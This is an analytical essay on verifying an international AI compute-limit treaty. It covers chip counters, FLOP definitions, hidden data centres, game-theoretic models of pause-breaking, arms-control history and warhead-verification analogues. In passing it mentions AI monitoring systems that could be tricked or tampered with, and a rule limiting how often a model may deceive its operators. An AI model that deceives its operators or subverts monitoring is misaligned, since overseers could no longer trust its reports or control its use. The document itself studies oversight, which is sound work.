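Some of the methods that still need research already have working parts. The H100 contains counters that record how many operations it performs. Nvidia included them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software, so a rival government could not rely on them. Designs for a protected counter exist, but as of April 2026 no published prototype had withstood physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

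A protected counter would not have to withstand every attack. A government with a good laboratory could probably open one of its own chips and alter it, but to train a large model it would have to alter thousands, and inspectors who examined a random sample would probably notice. Ansari therefore compares the aim to the IAEA's seals on nuclear containers, which can be broken but not without leaving a trace. He worries more about someone building a weakness into the chips at the factory, because every chip would then have it.

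He finds that the automatic methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed, but he rates visits by inspectors as both ready for use and well suited to a treaty. Two governments in a hurry could start with inspectors, cameras and power meters, and replace some of them as better chips arrived. This would mean allowing more foreigners into more data centres. So far no rival governments have tried even the simplest of these methods on each other's AI chips.

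### What inspectors would have to agree on

Negotiators who rely on counting chips still need shared technical knowledge, but their questions are about measurement rather than how models behave. They can settle many of these questions by writing a definition.

Negotiators would have to define an operation, for example. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, with 8-bit ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations. Suppose a developer performs 2 × 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers. The run just complies if each counts as half a 16-bit operation, but it is twice the legal size if each counts fully. The draft uses the higher figure, so this run would be illegal.

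They would also need to agree on what counts as part of a training run, because otherwise two honest engineers could report different computing totals from the same records. A developer may abandon some early attempts, train a model for months, and then improve it in several shorter rounds. The draft covers the later rounds too, and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

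Even "AI chip" has no natural boundary, since engineers can train a model on chips meant for video games. The draft gets around this by measuring the computing power of a whole group of chips. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform in a second by the length of the numbers in bits, which for the H100 gives

989 × 16 = 15,824,

in trillions of bit-operations a second. Any group of chips that adds up to more than 16 times this figure must go on the register, whatever the manufacturer calls them. A group here means chips in the same place, or chips with a connection between them faster than 25 gigabits a second, well beyond a normal home connection.

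These definitions resemble the START rule that counted all the bombs on an aircraft as one warhead. Each side would argue for the definition that suited its own chips. But the number of operations in a training run follows from the records and the definition, so engineers who accept both should get the same answer. American and Chinese engineers already use the same units and similar formulas. The 1959 dispute over seismic magnitudes was different because it concerned a fact about the earth that neither delegation knew.

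### Limits on research

The draft treaty also restricts research, and inspectors would need to know much more about AI to enforce this. Better training methods let a developer get a more capable model from the same compute, so Scher and colleagues want to ban research on such methods as well as large training runs. They would keep a list of approved techniques, and inspectors would read the code of any run above 10^22 FLOP to check that it used nothing else.

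An inspector who reads training code has to judge whether an unfamiliar step is a harmless variation or a forbidden improvement. This requires expertise in how models learn, and American and Chinese experts would have to reach the same judgement. Judging a training step is still easier than predicting what a finished model will do, and training is the part of AI that engineers in the two countries understand best and where their knowledge overlaps most.

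The small scale of much research is a greater obstacle. Scher, who also helped write the draft treaty, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them, but they might have learned a good deal by then.

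He lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. His main hope for discovering secret projects is whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Their job is easier because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. For known companies, he prefers programs that automatically read code and research notes and call in a human only when they find something suspicious. Inspectors would then have to trust the judgement of an AI system and make sure that nobody had tricked or tampered with it.

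Even the number of experts may soon be a poor guide to whether a secret project exists, because AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Such a project might then need few people, leaving few who could reveal it. Scher expects hidden data centres to become the most serious problem.

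## How long would a limit on computing power keep its meaning?

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow more capable models every year. Hidden data centres would also become more dangerous, even if nobody built more of them. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1976, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

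The military value of a kiloton did change, though. A warhead's chance of destroying a missile silo depends on both its yield and how close it lands, and halving the typical miss distance has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Missile engineers needed years to achieve a gain of that size, while AI developers may need little more than a year.

### Where the extra capability comes from

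Much of the gain comes from better training methods, such as cleaner data or designs that use only some of a model's weights for each fragment of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that such improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can also save compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek took an open model with 32 billion weights and trained it further on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest. DeepSeek had trained another copy by trial and reward instead, and that one solved 47 per cent. Even if each example ran to 10,000 fragments and the model went through them all twice, the extra training took only

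6 × 32 billion × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP,

which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unrestricted. Distillation has limits, since the developer needs a good model to start from and a better one to copy. It would mostly help a country that is behind.

Finally, a finished model can do better if it computes for longer before answering, and a limit on training runs does not count that computation. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 7 × 10^10 operations to produce one fragment of text, so 100,000 fragments of reasoning would take about two billionths of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time developers began to use more compute for answers, more training by reward and models that reason in writing. These changes came together, so their effects are hard to separate. The paper found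 no acceleration on one coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

### What an inspector would have to find

Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency then grows sixfold a year. The table shows what a developer using H100 chips for 100 days, as before, would need to match a model that took the full 10^26 FLOP when the limit was set.

| Years after the treaty | Training compute | Chips | Electricity |
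|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

After about nine months the site would fall below 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. To keep a 90 per cent chance of noticing a gap in a register of a million chips, inspectors would have to increase their random checks from 79 to about 480 after one year and 2,900 after two, which is still manageable. But the 10,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could hide would be enough after only seven months.

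The example may exaggerate how fast small sites catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented figures, a method might cut the computing power needed by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP and by almost nothing at 10^20. A sixfold gain in the largest runs would then be smaller for someone with 130 chips.

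But the rate may rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of how much Anthropic's models speed up its research. She concludes that the company has probably passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the chips needed would fall from 29,000 to 800 in one year instead of two.

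### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute the best models need. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that he thought a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments.

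Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. If he is right, the limit in the example would still constrain the best models of 2026, but only barely.

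Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its models' pretraining loss in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before developers train it with rewards, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

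This does not show that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because a developer can also reduce the loss by using more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training had greatly improved the models. METR's data also show no comparable jump in a general index of capability. The evidence for a sudden change in pace is therefore weaker than the graph suggests, but a treaty negotiator still could not safely assume that the old pace would continue.

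### Gan's model of a pause

Two rival countries that agreed to stop improving their models altogether would still have to worry about growing compute, because a country that broke the agreement later would have more chips to do it with. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) works out how long such a pause could last. Gan starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader. When the pause begins, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's methods.

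If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The visible gap between the countries has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

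Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. He gives each country the following values:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries race. With a chance p of discovery, a cheat can expect

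p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2.

Once the chance of detection, p, reaches about 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is no better than the 2.5 from pausing. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even though about two secret programmes in three would escape discovery, because the penalty for being caught is so large.

The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring it takes to have a 32 per cent chance of discovering cheating in time. At the start of the pause, inspectors who took 31 months on average to discover cheating would be good enough, because they would sometimes discover it much earlier. The countries would accept monitoring only while it cost less than the 1.5 they gain by pausing instead of racing. In Gan's example, spending 1.5 on monitoring gives an average discovery time of 18 months, and so a 32 per cent chance of discovery within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up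 time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
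| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes pausing more valuable. Gan estimates that matching the leader's safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In his example, this raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes slightly less tempting and both countries will pay slightly more to prevent it. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheating country to catch up.

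### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the values in the payoff table for illustration and says that some aren't based on evidence, so the dates are examples rather than forecasts. The finding that catch-up time falls is more robust because it follows from growing compute, regardless of what the countries want.

His result depends on counting cheating as successful once the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still reaches the final level of AI after the leader, even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. If only the final level counted, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a cyberattack.

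He also holds the length of the leader's own opportunity to cheat constant at 12 months. If growing computing power shortens that period too, cooperation may end in month 12.4. And if the follower gets only 41 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, cooperation ends in month 2.5. This is relevant to the United States and China, whose engineers already use similar methods.

Fear of AI can give governments a reason to sign an agreement but, if it is strong enough, leave them unwilling to enforce it. Gan assumes governments believe a race would carry a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario behind his model puts the chance at 80 per cent. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. After about six months, safety research lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but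 cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and their visits cost money but reveal no secrets. Both assumptions favour agreement. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals, which might help, because a country that expects to renew has more to lose by cheating. Even when both countries would gain from cooperating, they might race because each expects the other to. Still, his example shows that a long pause needs more than an accurate count of chips on the first day. Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, which would last far beyond any date in the table.

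### Lowering the limit

Lawmakers could revise the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic began recommending that American rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the threshold in California and New York law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the change by saying the higher threshold could miss capable models. Sacks objected that the lower one would burden smaller companies and help richer ones.

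An American legislature can change a limit on computing power by itself, but changing one set by treaty requires the other side's consent. A treaty can make changes easier. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets governments vote to tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. If a treaty has only two members, however, each can still veto a change by voting against it.

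Negotiators could instead agree in advance on a schedule that divides the limit by six every year, so nobody would have to assess a model. But after three years, the limit would be eight times too high if efficiency actually grew twelvefold a year, or eight times too low, forbidding harmless work, if it grew threefold. Even a correct schedule would make violations harder to detect, because it would lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years, and the sites needed for 10^24 FLOP are small and hard to find.

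### Limiting chips or research instead

A limit on each country's total computing power would cover training, experiments and running finished models. It would also address Gan's problem, since the catch-up time in his model shrinks only because compute grows. But methods might keep improving through secret work or research in other countries. In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year. If a sixfold gain in efficiency worked like extra chips, the time to respond could shrink faster than in his example, even without new chips.

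Fewer chips would slow the search for better methods as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Halving the compute for research would cut progress by about 27 per cent if labour stayed the same. The cut would be larger if AI systems did much of that labour, because they run on chips too.

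*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and the company uses about half its compute to serve customers. Companies would log every job and the chips, data and model it used. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors would still need a rule for deciding which research counts towards the limit.

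### Does a revised threshold require a common view of capabilities?

A fixed schedule for adjusting the limit does not require a shared technical understanding, at least until someone thinks the schedule is wrong. The two sides would then need a way to measure what a given amount of compute can achieve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models. Two governments could borrow the idea and measure each year how much compute it takes to reach a given loss on the same text. They would need to understand the measurement but not why the model works.

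Loss is a poor guide to capability, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss doesn't account for training by reward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside, 机器之心 reports, for instance by changing how they finish the first stage of training. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that a limit on that stage would encourage developers to rely more on training by reward, which has its own safety problems.

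Kaplan would add tests of finished models, but a compute limit was meant to avoid such tests because they are unreliable. Negotiators could still use them occasionally to agree that the limit had become too high, without having to judge every model. They could then bargain over a new limit, as nuclear negotiators bargained over inspections.

Negotiators would have unequal information about how much capability a given amount of compute produces. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he cannot see their data, and he says that disclosing Anthropic's figures would hurt it competitively. A country with better methods gets more capability from the same permitted compute, so it would benefit from a high limit and have a reason to hide how little compute it needs.

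## Are secrecy and conflicting interests bigger obstacles than missing knowledge?

A country with better training methods than its rival wants to keep them secret, and inspectors in its data centres might discover them. It could agree with the rival on every definition, intend to keep its promises and still refuse inspections. Verifiable agreements may therefore be rare because governments fear what else inspectors would learn, even when they know how to check each other.

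### Coe and Vaynman's theory

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. Two rivals who both built fewer weapons could save money and leave the balance between them unchanged, but they rarely agree to do so, seemingly because each fears that the other will cheat in secret. A state that isn't cheating could prove it by allowing inspections, but its rival might then learn about its defenses too.

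An agreement therefore needs monitoring good enough to deter the inspected state from cheating. But the monitoring mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned in an attack or an arms race.

A simple example with invented values shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to each state. For the inspected state, cheating is worth 16 if it stays secret and 4 if the other side discovers it. If monitoring discovers cheating with probability t, a cheat can expect

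4t + 16(1 − t),

which is no better than 10 once t reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose the inspecting state's satellites alone would discover cheating 20 per cent of the time. If it broke the agreement knowing only what the satellites show, it would get 6. Inspections raise t, but they also reveal weaknesses, so breaking the agreement becomes worth

6 + 8(t − 0.2).

This stays at or below 10 as long as t is no more than 70 per cent. An inspection system that catches cheating between 50 and 70 per cent of the time would therefore suit both states.

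| Situation | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 per cent | 70 per cent | Yes |
| Inspections reveal 2.5 times as much | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | No |
| The same, but satellites alone detect 35 per cent | 50 per cent | 55 per cent | Yes, narrowly |
| The original example, but secret cheating is worth 28 | 75 per cent | 70 per cent | No |

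If satellites alone reached 50 per cent in the original example, the two states would need no inspections.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could increase monitoring until cheating was almost certain to fail. The model explains why states withhold access, but it assumes that inspectors with enough access can recognise a violation. That assumption is reasonable for missile silos, but it fails for a rule about how often an AI model may deceive its operators, since inspectors could have every weight and every record and still not know whether the model complied.

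### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors at some sites. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search presidential palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

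The evidence about Saddam's motives is strong. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had posed no such risk. That conclusion is harder to accept, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limiting air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain didn't want. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise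 if they saw how little Britain had.

Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with SALT I, which succeeded in 1972. The freeze would have required inspections that neither government really wanted, but by 1972 satellites could count silos instead. They acknowledge that the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so satellites may not fully explain the different outcomes.

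The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports them better, because the two governments changed their minds about the risk of inspections while the missiles stayed the same. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

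One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside but had second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

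Soviet politicians concluded that their generals were mostly afraid of embarrassment. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", but the politicians overruled him.

In all these cases, fear of exposure affected what governments were willing to sign. It is less clear that this fear was usually the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and the rivals had other reasons to refuse. Public positions can also mislead. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

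The scanner also shows that secrecy and missing knowledge aren't entirely separate problems. Because engineers knew how to measure one part of a missile, inspectors could check a factory without seeing everything in it.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley applies this theory to his imagined agreement, in which China and the United States declare large training runs in advance. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and request a visit if the two didn't match. Both countries could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other with a very large training run.

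He first warns that evidence of compliance is often in the same place as valuable secrets. The same group of chips may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and work for the army. Records that show the size of a training run might also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are.

He warns that better analysis won't necessarily help, because it makes monitoring more intrusive as well as more accurate. Even a list of the hours when chips were busy might reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model, if it is combined with satellite images, hiring data and published research. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from the data it hands over today.

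Politicians must decide how much doubt is acceptable, because no instrument can determine that. Opponents of a treaty can present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

Daley argues mainly that solving one of these problems can worsen another. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand stricter monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools could speed up this cycle because they help both inspectors and spies.

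The cycle is plausible, but history doesn't suggest it is inevitable. The scanner at the missile factory made an agreement easier, and Washington demanded fewer test ban inspections as seismology improved. Daley hopes to slow the cycle with "filterability". Monitoring equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. He admits nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. He cites recent research that measured and reduced information leaks, but only in six narrowly defined verification tasks.

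### Identifying a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear researchers have been trying to build this kind of filter for decades. Past treaties mainly limited missiles, submarines and bombers. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators could leave out stored warheads because nobody could use them in a surprise attack. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the objects were real warheads, but the radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its design. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons. The publications that followed are probably the most precise public source on how a real weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament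 Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only a simple answer. American, Russian and IAEA experts designed one between 1996 and 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. It answered three questions with a green or red light:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
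- Is there more of it than an agreed amount?

The experts then had to decide who would build the device. If the inspectors supplied it, the host country might suspect a hidden recorder, and if the host supplied it, the inspectors might suspect it was rigged to always show a green light. Mayhew (2021) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that the experts agreed to design, build and test it together. The governments ended the initiative before the experts finished, although American and Russian scientists later demonstrated a prototype. Mayhew thinks the equipment problem was probably solvable and that fading political interest did more harm.

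Britain and Norway worked on a barrier of their own from 2010 to 2015. It tests whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*.

Modern electronics make such devices harder to trust, because a chip with millions of transistors could hide a function that no X-ray would reveal. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, therefore built a device from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to examine individually. A machine sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival times reveal what the object contains. The device counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals and discards the rest. Only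 15 of its parts carry the full signal.

It distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. But Kowitt and colleagues haven't tested it on a warhead, and they leave open how two governments would certify the parts or the rest of the equipment.

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical version that compares an object with a reference warhead, perhaps one that inspectors have picked from a deployed missile. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles.

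Suppose the reference warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one tube. The host secretly puts 500 bubbles in that tube beforehand, and fills every other tube so that an identical warhead would bring each total to about 1,200. If the inspected object is identical, the inspectors see the same total everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. A fake that let through enough neutrons to make 850 bubbles in the first tube would produce a total of 1,350 there.

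The host might try to cheat by filling the tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of tubes for every object, including the reference warhead, and the inspectors randomly assign the sets to the objects. With ten objects and a 10 per cent chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, a cheating host would escape detection at most 19 per cent of the time. More tests would reduce this chance.

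Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. The genuine pattern passed, and they easily detected three of the four fakes: one with the cubes reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least as extreme 1.3 per cent of the time, so they recommended stricter or repeated tests for such small changes.

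Repeated tests can reveal secrets if the method is badly designed. A different system gives inspectors a single number for each angle from which they test an object. Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a mathematical method for reconstructing a symmetrical object from many such numbers. Their calculation leaves out a metal foil of secret composition that the host would use to disguise the readings, so they did not break the system. But their work shows why negotiators would have to agree on how many tests inspectors may run, as well as on what each result reveals.

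### Checking a training run without seeing the model

The AI equivalent is Shavit's scheme, in which inspectors repeat parts of a training run and check the results against fingerprints of the model's weights that the developer recorded earlier. Anyone with the weights can calculate their fingerprint, but nobody can recover the weights from it or, in practice, find other weights that match it. The developer can therefore give inspectors the fingerprints without revealing the model, and can't later change its account of the training.

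A small random sample is enough to check a record, as it is for a chip register. If 5 per cent of the pieces in the record are false, checking 59 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece, whether the record has ten thousand pieces or a million.

But repeating even one piece requires the actual weights, data and code. Stealing these would be worse than learning a few facts about a warhead, since a rival with the weights could run the model. The calculation would therefore have to run on a sealed computer that shows inspectors only whether the result matches. This is another information barrier, but it would be harder to build. Kowitt and colleagues gave up digital chips because nobody could inspect millions of transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, and ordinary electrical parts can't replace it.

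The repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original, because computers round numbers and the last digits can change when many chips add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting a cheat exploit the allowance.

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed computer unnecessary, because a developer could prove mathematically that it had performed the declared calculation without showing anyone the weights or data. The difficulty is the amount of computation these proofs require. In 2024 the computer scientist Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced them for training an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Each training step, on only 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove. DeepSeek's V3 uses 3,700 times as many weights to process each fragment of text, and it was trained on trillions of fragments.

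Estimates for methods that rely on secure hardware are more hopeful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which AI chips would work only if a protected processor confirmed that an internationally approved program was checking the model's inputs and outputs. It estimates that developing this system would take one to four years. It also suggests repeating parts of a training run to check that a developer had left out dangerous information that the countries had agreed to exclude.

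*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers checks that protect secrets especially important, and perhaps especially feasible, for large-scale AI. But it notes that nuclear researchers had decades to refine their methods, while governments have paid close attention to advanced AI only since 2023. So far, researchers have shown that parts of such checks work on small models or with cooperative users, but no government has relied on one to verify a rival's most valuable model.

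### Would a country that expects to win accept a limit?

Even a perfect filter wouldn't help if one of the countries didn't want an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) observes that discussions of arms control often focus on how to share information safely, and he examines why adversaries negotiate at all.

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Extra missiles therefore brought little advantage, and each side gave up little by limiting them. Mayhew and colleagues describe preserving this balance as the main goal of past treaties. AI may not produce a similar balance. Daley warns that a country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Monitoring that revealed this lead would hurt the country by warning its rival, even if it exposed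 no other secrets.

Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 20 to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a limit on both countries is worth 12 to each. A country that puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent expects 10 from racing, so it prefers the limit, but one that puts its chance at 70 per cent expects 14 and refuses the limit.

More shared knowledge could help or hurt. If both countries believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, at least one would be wrong, and better information might persuade it to accept a limit. But if both were unsure and then learned that one was far ahead, the leader would lose its reason to sign. A shared belief that racing is dangerous could also change the result. If both thought a race had a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that left them with nothing, the confident country would expect only 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 from racing and would prefer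 the limit.

Countries have overestimated their lead before. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four. An AI lead could also be short, since American and Chinese engineers use similar methods and can learn from each other's models. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which might let the leader pull further ahead. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger, and a government's decision will depend on which one it expects.

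The superpowers also had reasons besides parity to sign the nuclear treaties. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI systems away from others while still competing with each other.

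### The case against arms control

Some sceptics think that rivals with hostile aims will never keep an agreement that matters. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States observes treaties strictly, while its adversaries ignore inconvenient rules and use the treaties to restrain American programmes. She also rejects the idea that negotiations improve relations. Keith Payne argues in the foreword that better relations make agreement possible, by which time governments need arms control less.

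Dodge can cite real violations. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the worst example, and the 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it. Russian and American experts shared a technical language and had a commission for resolving such disputes, but these did not save the treaty.

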